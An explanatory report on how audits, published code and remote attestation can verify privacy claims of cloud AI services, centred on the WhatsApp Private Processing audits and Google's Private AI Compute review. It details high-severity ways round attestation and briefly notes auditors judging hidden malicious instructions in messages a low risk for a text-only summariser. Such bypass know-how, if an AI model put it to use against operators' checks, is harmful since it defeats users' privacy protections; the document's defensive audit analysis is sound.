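# Security Audits and Public Source Code as Ways to Verify the Privacy of Cloud AI Services

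## What a cloud AI privacy claim says and how outsiders can check it

Cloud AI services run a model on the provider's servers and send its answers back to the user's phone or computer. The most capable models need far more memory and processing power than a phone has, so the user's text has to leave the device. Providers promise to keep the text private, which usually means that they keep no copy after sending the answer and that nobody who works for them can read it before then.

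Users cannot see the servers, so they cannot check either half of the privacy claim from their phones. Outsiders have two ways to check. In an audit, the company hires a firm and shows it part of the closed system, and everyone else relies on the firm's report. In public inspection, the company publishes the code, and anyone with the skill and time can examine it.

### One request, from phone to server and back

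Suppose a user asks a cloud model to summarize eighty unread messages in a family group chat. One message mentions a diagnosis, and another mentions an account number. The app on the phone combines the messages with an instruction to form the prompt, which is the text the model will read. The app may already keep a copy in its history or in a crash report.

The phone encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. TLS protects the prompt only until it reaches the machine at the other end of the connection. In many services that machine is a load balancer, a server that spreads incoming requests over many others, and it decrypts the prompt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of its cloud AI system, describes how engineers troubleshooting a fault at the load balancer can leave thousands of requests in a log. If the user bought access through a reseller,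 the reseller's servers handle the request as well.

Behind the load balancer, an application server checks the account and often writes the conversation to a database so that the user can reopen it later. A program called a safety classifier checks the prompt for misuse and produces a verdict, which the company may keep even after it deletes the text. Then the prompt reaches the model server. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that the prompt ordinarily sits in memory there as plain text. The host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. Model servers also commonly cache their intermediate calculations on a prompt to speed up follow-up questions, and that cache is derived from the family's messages too.

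Administrators can also create copies of user data. During an outage, they can generally log in to a live server through a remote shell, and Apple points out that someone backing up data in a hurry may include user data. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. The AI's answer then travels back through the same machines, and a summary that mentions the diagnosis is as sensitive as the original message.

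Most of these copies can be made without bad intent, but once they exist, other people, including courts, can get access to them. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the *New York Times*' copyright suit.

Messaging apps avoid the problem with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, but a cloud AI service cannot do the same because the model has to read the messages to summarise them. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes them as several orders of magnitude away from practical use on models of this size. A machine on the provider's side therefore has to hold the prompt in readable form, and the privacy claim is largely about that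 machine and the systems around it.

### Five claims inside one

"Nobody can read your messages" bundles together several claims. Evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

- Which software runs. A provider can show the world one program and run another, or run a newer version with one extra line of logging. Evidence on this has to come from the running machine.
- What that software does. Somebody has to read the program or take it apart.
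- Whether anything is stored or sent out. This depends on the program, and also on the disks, backups, monitoring tools and network connections around it. The strictest standard is stateless processing, which keeps nothing derived from a request once the answer has gone back.
- Whether one user can be singled out. A service could treat nearly everyone honestly and steer one journalist's requests to a doctored server. To rule that out, a checker needs to know how requests find their way to machines and what the routing system learns about the sender.
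- Who controls the hardware. A person with physical access to a server may defeat protections that hold against any software. The evidence lies in factories, delivery records and data centres, and reading code will not turn it up.

Apple built its system around a similar list of requirements. One is that staff must have no privileged access, even while fixing an outage.

It also matters whom the claim protects users from. Protecting them from an insider, meaning one dishonest employee, is a fairly ordinary security task that involves limiting and logging access. Protecting them from the operator, the company that runs the service, is much harder because the operator writes the software and can change it at any time. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. In the ordinary service that handled the family chat, it includes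 nearly every machine on the route. Most technical work in this field is meant to shrink it.

### What an auditor does and how much the auditor sees

Companies use the word "audit" for two different products. A security assessment is a technical review in which a hired firm spends a limited time, days or weeks, examining the system, usually with access to documents and source code, and delivers a list of findings. An assurance report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether the company's stated controls worked. The common kinds are SOC 2, which companies normally show to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and SOC 3, a shorter version for the public.

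SOC 2 reports come in two types. According to *Claude Enterprise Security 2026*, a guide for corporate buyers on a personal blog, a Type I report covers the controls on a single date, while for a Type II report the auditor tests them over a period, typically six to twelve months. Anthropic has a Type II report covering security, availability and confidentiality, according to the guide.

The accountant tests only the controls the company has stated. If a control reads "only approved staff may open the request logs", the accountant can sample a year of access records, find no breach and give a clean opinion, even though the logs may be full of prompts. A security assessment is more likely to catch the logging itself, if the assessors see the relevant code. But an assessment finished in March doesn't cover the version released in April, whereas the accountant's opinion covers a period of time.

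How much either kind of auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them touch.

| Access | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing only | Holes that any attacker on the internet could find, such as a server that answers without a password | Everything behind the public interface, including logs and staff access |
| Documents | Flaws in the design | Whether engineers built what the documents describe |
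| Binaries (compiled programs) | What the program does, including functions that the documents leave out | The programmers' names and comments, which makes the work slow; whether the servers run this binary |
| Source code | Logging calls and errors of logic, much faster than from a binary | Whether the servers run this code, and with which settings |
| Production systems | Real settings, real logs and the list of people with access, on the days of the visit | Changes after the auditor has left |

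A deeper level does not always include the shallower ones. A firm that reads every line of source code but never sees a live server cannot tell whether somebody left a debugging switch on. Some claims cannot be checked without production access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a tamper-proof log of every time a reviewer opens a customer's retained conversation. That is a good control if it works as described, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it does.

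Companies can choose to let outside researchers work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out terms under which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They assess the safety of the models and the systems that monitor them. The arrangement does not cover customer privacy, but the same kind of access would work well for checking privacy too.

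### What the public can inspect

The word "open", like "audit", is used loosely. Publicly inspectable source code is code that anyone may read. Open-source code also has a licence that lets people reuse and change it. The right to read matters most for checking a privacy claim, though a restrictive licence can hinder checks if it stops researchers from compiling the code or publishing what they find.

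A company can publish the compiled program that runs on its servers, called a binary, with or without the source code. Apple mainly did this, publishing binaries for every production release and source code for some security-critical parts. A binary is much harder to read than source code, but it is what the servers actually run, whereas a source repository may be out of date or incomplete.

Public source code may attract a dozen expert reviewers or none, because nobody has to inspect it. A hired audit firm, by contrast, has a contract and a deadline.

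Publishing source code also doesn't prove that a server is running it. Apple points out that even if a cloud AI service consisted entirely of open-source software, a phone or browser would have no widely available way to confirm that the server was running that software unmodified. An auditor who reads the source code can't confirm this from the code alone either. Remote attestation is the technique for checking it.

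### How a phone can check a server

The technique starts with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a protected virtual machine that isolates and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends the protection to the chips that run the model.

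When a TEE starts, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. A fingerprint function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the file gives an entirely different result. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint.

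Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of the measurement (the software's fingerprint), which a client, here the user's phone, can check before it sends any data. The signing key sits inside the processor, and a chain of certificates links it to the chip maker. The phone also needs a list of approved measurements, which it gets from a public transparency log. The operator can add entries to this log but cannot remove any without being detected.

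The two strings above can stand for two releases of a server program. The operator has published the first release and entered 2cf24dba in the log. The phone is about to send the eighty messages.

1. The phone picks a random number, say 58213, and asks the server for a signed report that includes it.
2. The processor returns a report with the measurement 2cf24dba, the number 58213 and a public encryption key. The matching private key exists only inside the TEE.
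3. The phone makes the three checks that Bicakci lists. The signature must lead back to the chip maker. The measurement must match an approved one. The random number must be the one the phone has just sent, because otherwise somebody could replay an old report from an honest machine.
4. All three checks pass. The phone encrypts the messages with the key from the report and sends them. The load balancer now carries text that it cannot decrypt.

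Next month an engineer adds a line that writes prompts to disk, and starts the new release without entering it in the log. The processor measures the software it has loaded and reports the fingerprint 185f8db3. The signature is valid and the number is fresh, but that fingerprint is not in the log, so the phone does not send the messages. The operator cannot make the server report the old fingerprint, because the processor computes and signs the value itself.

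The operator could add 185f8db3 to the log, and the phone would then accept it, so a transparency log does not block bad software. But each addition leaves a permanent public entry, so a researcher can notice and ask about a version built for one target or for one night.

To check whether the binary with fingerprint 2cf24dba was built from the published source, a researcher has to compile that source and compare fingerprints. Ordinary compilers often write dates and file paths into their output, so two people who compile the same source can get different binaries and therefore different fingerprints. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the same binary. Without one, the researcher has to analyse the binary directly or trust somebody who watched the build.

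When all the links are in place, a client can check the server before sending a prompt, and an auditor can later use the public logs to see what ran on a given day (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). The slowdown seems small. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built such an exchange around an Nvidia H100 processor and found the added delay negligible for large enough models, such as Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open model.

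Attestation identifies which software is running. Auditors and people who read the source code must still check what that software does, since an approved program may keep the data it reads. The hardware maker also remains part of the trusted computing base, because the whole chain of trust depends on its signature.

### Who offers what in late 2026

Most chatbot users have only a policy to rely on. Anthropic retains the prompts and responses of users on its consumer plans. OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the offer has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

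Business customers can get stronger terms by contract. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing. The only exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law obliges it to report. Anthropic has offered approved customers a similar arrangement but kept the results of its safety classifiers. Those results derive from the request, so "zero retention" in this sense is weaker than stateless processing.

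In 2026, safety monitoring gave the two companies a reason to keep more data. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The argument is reasonable, but customers disliked the requirement. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change.

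Both companies then looked for a way to monitor without holding the data. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff see only the type of alert and its severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a comparable design on 1 September, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own keys. The system reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers who do not adopt it can still use the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the standard retention terms, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains.

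Customer-held storage improves privacy because the customer can set the access rules and log every read. But those controls do not extend to the model server. The prompt must still pass through the provider's machines, and customers rely mainly on the contract for assurance that no copy remains there.

Attested processing is meant to cover that step, and a few large providers now sell it or are trying it out:

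- Microsoft's Azure cloud has a confidential inferencing service, which Bicakci describes as a model running inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. A publicly verifiable policy lists the approved versions of the model and its surrounding software.
- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted tier to Model Vault, its service for customers who want a deployment of their own, on 16 September 2026.
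- OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the product is at the alpha stage and has no date for general release.
- Anthropic has published a reference design. The *Confidential Inference Paper* calls it a sketch, and its section on threats is explicitly no full security review of a finished system.

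Outsiders could not fully check Cohere's privacy claims after its launch. The company told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, and that Intel's Trust Authority, the chip maker's checking service, holds the approved fingerprints, or "golden values". Kerner could not establish whether fingerprints are compared with these values on every request or only once, when the machine starts. Cohere plans to make its full serving code open source so that independent auditors can confirm that the code does not log or export data. Until then, a customer can verify that the approved software is running but has to trust Cohere's account of what it does.

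Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells private AI processing and so has an interest in the matter, argued that a private version of ChatGPT would require OpenAI to open its infrastructure code to auditors and users. The large attested systems already in service for consumers come from Apple, Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Each company gave outsiders a different mix of code, binaries and audit reports.

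## WhatsApp's message summaries: two audits with access to the source code

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but its AI summaries come from a model in Meta's data centres that has to process the decrypted messages. Meta built a system called Private Processing to do this and promised that not even its own engineers would be able to see the messages. Before the launch, it let two security firms read the source code. Both published long reports, NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

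Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets three requirements. No other system, including Meta's own, may access messages during processing or on their way to be processed. Any attempt to change this protection must either stop the service or become publicly visible. Users and security researchers must be able to check the guarantees for themselves.

### From the phone to the model and back

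The family group chat example in the previous section resembles WhatsApp's message summaries. When the user taps a button, the app bundles the text of the messages with the senders' display names and the phone's country setting. It leaves out photos, videos, and any messages that have already disappeared.

The app sends the encrypted bundle to a relay at Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees the phone's network address but cannot read the content, and it passes the bundle to Meta without the address. An anonymous token shows Meta that the request comes from a WhatsApp user, but not which one. As long as Fastly and Meta do not pool their records, Meta should be unable to single out one user. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately depend on Fastly's concern for its reputation.

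At Meta, a protected virtual machine called the orchestrator receives the messages and forwards them to a second machine, where a model writes the summary. The orchestrator then has a third machine check the summary against Meta's content standards. All three use AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and the two that run models also have Nvidia H100 chips in confidential mode. The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation before sending the messages, and the orchestrator checks the other two machines. Neither firm found any sign that this design gave Meta access to messages or kept them afterwards, but both found ways a dishonest employee could have bypassed its protections.

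Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, keeps the log of approved measurements. Meta submits the measurement of each new software image, Cloudflare signs it, and the phone rejects any machine that lacks a signed entry. This log is weaker than the append-only log described earlier. Bakos Lang and colleagues saw no sign of the linked data structure that normally lets outsiders detect a deleted or altered entry. Hess and colleagues warned that Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the log's history or show different histories to different researchers. Meta replied that this would require the two companies to collude, and that future versions will let outsiders check the log cryptographically.

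At the time of the audits, Meta planned to release the compiled server images to anyone who accepts its terms. The public gets only fingerprints of the model and its standing instructions, but hired reviewers can see the contents under a confidentiality agreement. The WhatsApp app's source code is secret, although anyone can reverse-engineer the copy on their own phone.

### What the firms did and how many problems they found

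NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the summary service in the first half of 2025. Its specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mostly read source code but also tried out test deployments. They rated three of their 21 findings as medium risk, 14 as low and four as informational. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and was still working on the repair for one low-risk finding.

Six Trail of Bits consultants reviewed the system from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review: two on the design, six on the infrastructure in Meta's network and four on the code. They had the source code, the documents and access to deployed machines, and they treated dishonest Meta employees as the main adversary. They did not examine Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's service or the firmware of AMD and Nvidia.

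They reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight open. The open issues are all low-severity or informational, and Meta gave its reasons for each, but two of the partly fixed issues are high-severity. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) therefore gives Meta too much credit when it says that the company addressed every issue before release.

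Press accounts also disagree about when the Trail of Bits report became public. CyberInsider gives 7 April 2026, but that is the date of a blog post explaining the findings in plainer terms, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The report itself is dated 26 August 2025. NCC Group's report has the same date, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) announced it the next day. heise online's *Writing Help*, an article about another WhatsApp feature, linked to both reports before the blog post appeared. The Trail of Bits report was therefore public before April 2026, most likely from late August 2025.

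### Four ways round a valid attestation

Four of the high-severity flaws would have let an attacker read messages even though the phone's attestation check succeeded. The consultants found these flaws with access to the source code, but someone with less access could have found some of them too.

**Settings loaded after the measurement.** When a protected machine started, it read settings from a disk supplied by the host computer. The processor had already taken its measurement, so nothing on the disk affected the fingerprint. One of the files could make the machine load an extra program, so a Meta employee with access to the host could have added one that copied every message into a log. Phones would still have received the approved fingerprint. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and limits each value to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits or a few harmless symbols.

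Nobody could have found this flaw by testing from a phone, because the server would have behaved normally. A researcher with the server image could have found it by reading the image's start-up scripts, which are plain text and include the commands that copy files from the outside disk. Source code and documents would have made the search faster.

**Unmeasured hardware tables.** An operating system identifies a computer's hardware by reading a set of tables, which can also contain small programs for it to run. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. WhatsApp's measurement left them out, so a hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to the memory that held the messages. Hess and colleagues used this method to write to the memory of a test machine. Meta switched to a new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, which checks the tables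 against an expected fingerprint. That fingerprint is now part of the measurement.

This flaw also could not be detected from a phone. AMD already knew of the general weakness, so a well-read researcher could have run the server image on their own AMD machine, changed the tables and checked whether the measurement changed. This test requires the image and suitable hardware, but not the source code. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to publish tools for running the images outside its network, to make such experiments practical.

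**Unverified firmware versions.** AMD regularly fixes security holes in its processors' firmware, and WhatsApp is supposed to refuse processors with outdated versions. The app relied on the version number in the attestation report, but an attacker who had taken over old, faulty firmware could have made the firmware report the newest version.

AMD provides a safeguard against this. The key that signs the report depends on the firmware version, and AMD's certificate for that key includes the version number. A processor with old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version. The app had the certificate but never compared its version number with the one in the report. It now does and rejects a mismatch.

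The missing comparison was in the app, so anyone could in principle have found it by analysing the compiled program on their phone, though that is slow work. With the source code, both firms noticed that one function left out a check. A researcher testing from outside would have needed a forged report from a compromised processor to find it.

**Attestations that an attacker could replay.** WhatsApp's attestation reports did not contain the fresh random number described earlier, so a server could show the same report to any number of phones. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once and copied its report and private key could then have impersonated it from an ordinary computer. The machine did not have to be Meta's, because the app accepted any genuine AMD processor of the right kind. Each report now includes a random value from the phone's connection, and the phone checks that value.

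An outside researcher could have found this issue by connecting twice in quick succession with a modified app and receiving the same report both times.

Finding the four flaws did not strictly require source code. But the phone's own attestation check would have caught none of them, because it could only confirm that the approved software was running, or had once run, on a genuine processor. Source access let the auditors find all four within weeks and before launch. Outsiders with only the software images and the app could not have started looking until Meta released them.

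### Where the two firms disagreed

The two firms read much of the same code in the same months, but their lists of findings differ considerably.

| Flaw | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after the measurement | High | Low |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | High | No finding |
| Firmware version not compared with the certificate | High | Low |
| No random number in the attestation | High | No finding |
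| No attestation check on the Nvidia chips | High | No finding |
| Images with known holes accepted indefinitely | Informational | Medium |
| App accepts a machine with no log entry at all | No finding | Low |

Part of the difference comes from how the firms grade flaws. Trail of Bits grades the possible damage and lists the difficulty of an attack separately, while NCC Group combines the two in one score. Both firms agreed that an attack using the firmware flaw would be hard to carry out and would do serious damage.

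That does not explain the settings flaw, because both firms examined the same settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that somebody could change network addresses in it without detection, while Hess and colleagues noticed that it could be used to run a program. Anyone who read only the NCC Group report would think the flaw was minor.

The last row of the table shows what source code adds. The phone was supposed to reject any machine whose software was missing from Cloudflare's log. In the version that NCC Group read, the app checked the log entry only if the server sent one, and otherwise carried on. A comment in the source code marked this exception for removal. A researcher with only the app would have had to work out the exception from the machine code, without that comment.

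Since two capable teams disagreed this much, a third would probably have found more. Both reports include a warning that a review of limited length cannot be complete.

### What readers of the reports still cannot check

One of the two high-severity issues that Meta only partly fixed is about which processors the app should trust. Meta now publishes the identities of its processors in a log, but outsiders cannot use the log to check whether anyone has tampered with those processors.

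The other, TOB-WAPI-18 in the report, is that outsiders cannot rebuild the server images from public source code. During the review, Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in internal storage. A single developer could have swapped in a version with a weakened security check as part of a routine update. The altered image would have had its own fingerprint, which would have entered the log like any other. Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's security engineers, would ever discover such a change. Only an auditor with inside access could have found this problem, because an image contains no record of who compiled its parts.

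Meta now builds these parts automatically from recorded source code, or checks them against recorded fingerprints, so its own staff can trace an image back to its source. The builds are still not reproducible, so outsiders can't do the same and have to look for hidden changes in the compiled image. Meta says it is working to make the builds easier to reproduce.

Outsiders know even less about the model and its instructions. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the instructions and found them fit for purpose, but the public sees only a fingerprint. The fingerprint covers the contents of the files but not their names, so somebody could make the machine use a file for the wrong purpose without changing the fingerprint. Meta left this issue open, although the summary at the front of the Trail of Bits report counts it as resolved.

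It is also hard to confirm that the repairs are still in place. The Trail of Bits report identifies most of them by internal reference numbers that nobody outside Meta can look up, such as D74603096 for the replay flaw. A researcher could test the replay repair by connecting to the live service. Somebody would have to examine every new image to check the repairs to the settings and the hardware tables, and Meta has some control over when that work can start. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it.

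### How quickly the audits aged

The software changed during the audits. NCC Group reviewed the code as it stood at the start of its audit and warned that the launch version might differ. By the time Trail of Bits checked the fixes, Meta had replaced the software that runs the model with vLLM, an open-source program. The change removed one of the reported issues, but it also meant that some of the code reviewed in February was no longer in use. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days checking the fixes and did not review the whole system again.

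The two reports give different periods. After a retest on 10 April 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that phones accept a log entry for 90 days. Hess and colleagues, who began checking repairs on 23 April, give three weeks for server images. Meta may have shortened the period between the two checks, but the reports don't show which figure applies today.

A fix can also create new risks. NCC Group had objected that the main program ran with full administrator rights. It accepted Meta's plan to fix this by running the program in a container, a kind of sandbox inside the protected machine. Trail of Bits reviewed only the design document for this change, not the finished version, and warned that a program that escaped its container could produce false measurements.

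The audits covered only WhatsApp's apps and the summary service, and Meta has since added features that neither firm examined. Writing Help, the subject of heise online's article, uses Private Processing to help people with their messages. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI assistant. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), it runs on Private Processing and is available in WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app.

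The model may be different too. NCC Group examined a service that used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write summaries. AI CERTs says Incognito Chat uses Muse Spark, but AI CERTs is a certification company and not a strong source on this point.

Some of the auditors' conclusions depend on what the service does. Bakos Lang and colleagues saw little danger in malicious instructions hidden in messages, because the model read only text and could only write a summary. They advised Meta to reconsider if the service ever accepted images. *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026) describes the new chat as text-only at launch, so the text-only condition still held in May. But unlike a summary request, which stands alone, a chat has to carry earlier messages from one turn to the next, and neither firm tested how Meta does this.

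It is unclear whether anyone outside Meta has audited the newer features. AI CERTs' account of Incognito Chat cites the NCC Group audit from August 2025, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), from 18 August, still lists open questions about verification. Trail of Bits had recommended further reviews as the system developed. It also advised that whenever Meta has to withhold a new image, for instance to keep a vulnerability secret until it is fixed, an independent reviewer should examine the changes and publish the result.

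## Google's Private AI Compute: what the auditor could not check

Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025. The service runs Gemini models in the cloud on data that Google's AI features had previously processed on the phone, such as screen contents or end-to-end encrypted messages. Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute*, promised that nobody but the user could access this data, "not even Google".

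NCC Group, one of the two firms that audited WhatsApp's summaries, published a report on the system the same day. The report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reached a narrower conclusion than the launch post. It found that a dishonest employee would have great difficulty getting at user data, but that Google as an organisation could still do it.

### From the phone to Google's chips

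The phone encrypts its request and sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google. A frontend server at Google passes the request to a scheduling server, which picks a machine with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to run the model. Another group of servers, the AI Safety Modules, then checks the answer for copyrighted text and violations of Google's policies.

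The frontend, the scheduler and the safety servers run in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AMD processors. The TPUs are part of a separate "hardened" platform. According to Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), this platform offers protection comparable to a typical TEE, and nobody can open a remote shell on it, even in an emergency.

WhatsApp's system has a similar layout, but there the phone checks the server's attestation report itself. Google's own systems do most of that work for the phone:

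1. When a frontend server starts, it sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that manages every task in Google's network.
2. Borg Prime checks the report. If the server is running approved software on genuine hardware, Borg Prime gives it a signed token that expires after a while.
3. The phone encrypts its request for a public key that comes with its software. The matching private key sits in Keystore, another internal Google system.
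4. The frontend presents its token to Keystore, which then performs the decryption for it.

The servers behind the frontend also identify each other with tokens from Borg Prime. A phone can therefore check that it has reached a server Borg Prime approved, but its user has to trust Google about what that server runs. Google's brief calls this "internal-facing" attestation.

Google also has to limit how many requests each phone sends, ideally without learning which phone sent which request. It uses a blind signature, in which a server signs a token it cannot see. The arithmetic works even with numbers far too small to be secure. In this example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the server's secret exponent is 7, and its public exponent is 3.

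The phone chooses the token 5 and a random number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, to an issuance server along with proof that it is a genuine device. The server raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by its random number to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, Google can confirm the signature. The issuance server saw only 7 and 28, so it cannot match the token to the phone.

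### What the 100 person-days covered

Ten consultants worked on the review remotely between April and September 2025, with some further time for the public report.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Cryptography of the phone's encrypted session, and the links from the frontend to the model servers | 20 |
| Relay, transparency log, frontend source code and rules for outgoing data | 44 |
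| Writing and checking the public report | 15 |

That leaves 85 days of technical work, compared with the 115 days the same firm spent on WhatsApp's summaries. The consultants read all the source code of the frontend and found that it was concise and handled untrusted input safely.

The audit's scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps, and the code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants did check that Google used ALTS correctly. The whole design depends on Borg Prime and Keystore, but neither is on the list of components the consultants examined in detail.

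The WhatsApp audits found four ways to bypass WhatsApp's attestation. Google's system may have none of these flaws, but NCC Group's audit could not have ruled them out. Two involved the start-up of the protected machine, which at Google is part of the AMD platform that NCC Group did not review. The other two involved careless checking of the attestation report, and at Google, Borg Prime checks that report.

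Earlier in the year, NCC Group had reviewed a related product, a protected environment that Google sells to cloud customers (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025, *Confidential Space Security Assessment*). That was a separate review of a different platform, so it does not cover the parts of Private AI Compute that NCC Group could not check.

### Watching a crash by screen share

When a program crashes, the computer may save a copy of the program's memory, called a core dump, to help engineers find the fault. On these servers, a core dump could contain a user's messages. Google said it had switched core dumps off. The consultants read the configuration files but did not have permission to look at the live systems, so someone at Google shared a screen, crashed each of three programs and showed that no core dump appeared.

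This is audit by demonstration, in which the company operates the system and the auditor watches. The demonstration is better evidence than a document because a wrong setting might have shown up on the screen. But the consultants saw only the crashes that Google chose to cause, through Google's own tools, and they acknowledged that they had to trust those tools.

The demonstration showed that Google's crash tool displayed the program's error output, and any user data in that output would have been visible to developers. Google replied after the report that its software labels all processing of user data and removes everything except fixed text from the labelled log messages. An error such as "cannot read message" would keep those words but not the message itself. Google accepted that bugs could defeat this, and said it had automated tests to catch them. The consultants recommended that outside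 auditors evaluate the logging rules.

They ran into similar limits elsewhere:

- **Other programs.** Google's documents state that only three programs process raw user data: the frontend, the scheduler and the model server. The consultants had no feasible way to confirm that user data enters no other program. The three do not include the AI Safety Modules, which read the model's answers. Google may not count an answer as raw user data, but a summary of a private chat is hardly less sensitive than the chat.
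- **Outgoing connections.** The consultants went through more than 370 internal services that the three programs may contact. They gave each a quick look and marked the ones that seemed to affect privacy. Some of Google's links to service descriptions returned nothing. Others returned several results, and the consultants picked the likeliest. Google itself says that these rules mainly prevent accidents, since a malicious program could ignore them.
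- **Administrators' commands.** Google supplied two sets of access rules, a looser one for repairs and a stricter one for when the service is running. Both looked reasonable to the consultants, but they did not check how Google enforces them.

Anderson and colleagues begin this part of the report by saying that they completed everything in scope "with full coverage". That can only mean that they looked at every component on the list.

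With more access, an auditor could have put a unique phrase in a prompt, crashed the server without warning, and then searched the logs and disks for the phrase. Anderson and colleagues recommended testing the running system (dynamic testing) to confirm that the controls work as designed. NCC Group had been able to do some of this testing on development systems in its WhatsApp review.

### Eleven findings, none marked as fixed

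NCC Group rated three of its 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Its table lists all 11 as "Reported". Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker overload a server or phone, which threatens the service but not anyone's privacy.

The third, a timing attack, could reveal who sent a request. Suppose a phone contacts the issuance server at 3 a.m., and an anonymous request reaches the frontend a second later. If nobody else is using the service, Google can tell that both came from the same phone. Normally other people's requests hide the match, but some users still stand out, such as someone who regularly uploads very long documents or always sends two requests in a row. Each of the four steps in setting up a connection narrows the range of possible senders.

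Anderson and colleagues thought timing was the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could conceivably exploit it and would probably go unnoticed. They also thought exploiting it would be difficult, since the insider would need privileged access to a busy network. Google called the risk theoretical and argued that the number of users adds enough noise. The consultants understood that Google was developing a fix, but Google's published reply does not mention one.

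A smaller observation shows the value of public code. The phone's encrypted session uses Oak Session, an open-source library from Google. One of its functions should confirm that each successful attestation belongs to the current connection. If there are none, it has nothing to check and reports success. The consultants called the function "a bit fragile" but did not count it as a finding, because other parts of the library should prevent that situation. They printed the code and linked to the exact version, so any programmer can judge whether they were right. Outsiders can't do that for the frontend, because its code and NCC Group's detailed reports to Google are private.

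### Protection from insiders and from Google

Protecting data from an insider requires different controls than protecting it from the operator. Companies keep insiders from acting alone by requiring a second engineer to approve code changes and by having separate teams run the most sensitive systems. At Google, data can escape only through a failure of Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and each has its own procedures to stop any one person from subverting it.

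These controls do not restrain Google itself, because Google employs everyone involved and writes the procedures. According to Anderson and colleagues, Google could build a frontend that sends a copy of each request elsewhere, then have Borg Prime issue tokens for it as if it were the approved frontend. Users' phones would not detect the change. They conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google might decide this under pressure, for example from a court or a government.

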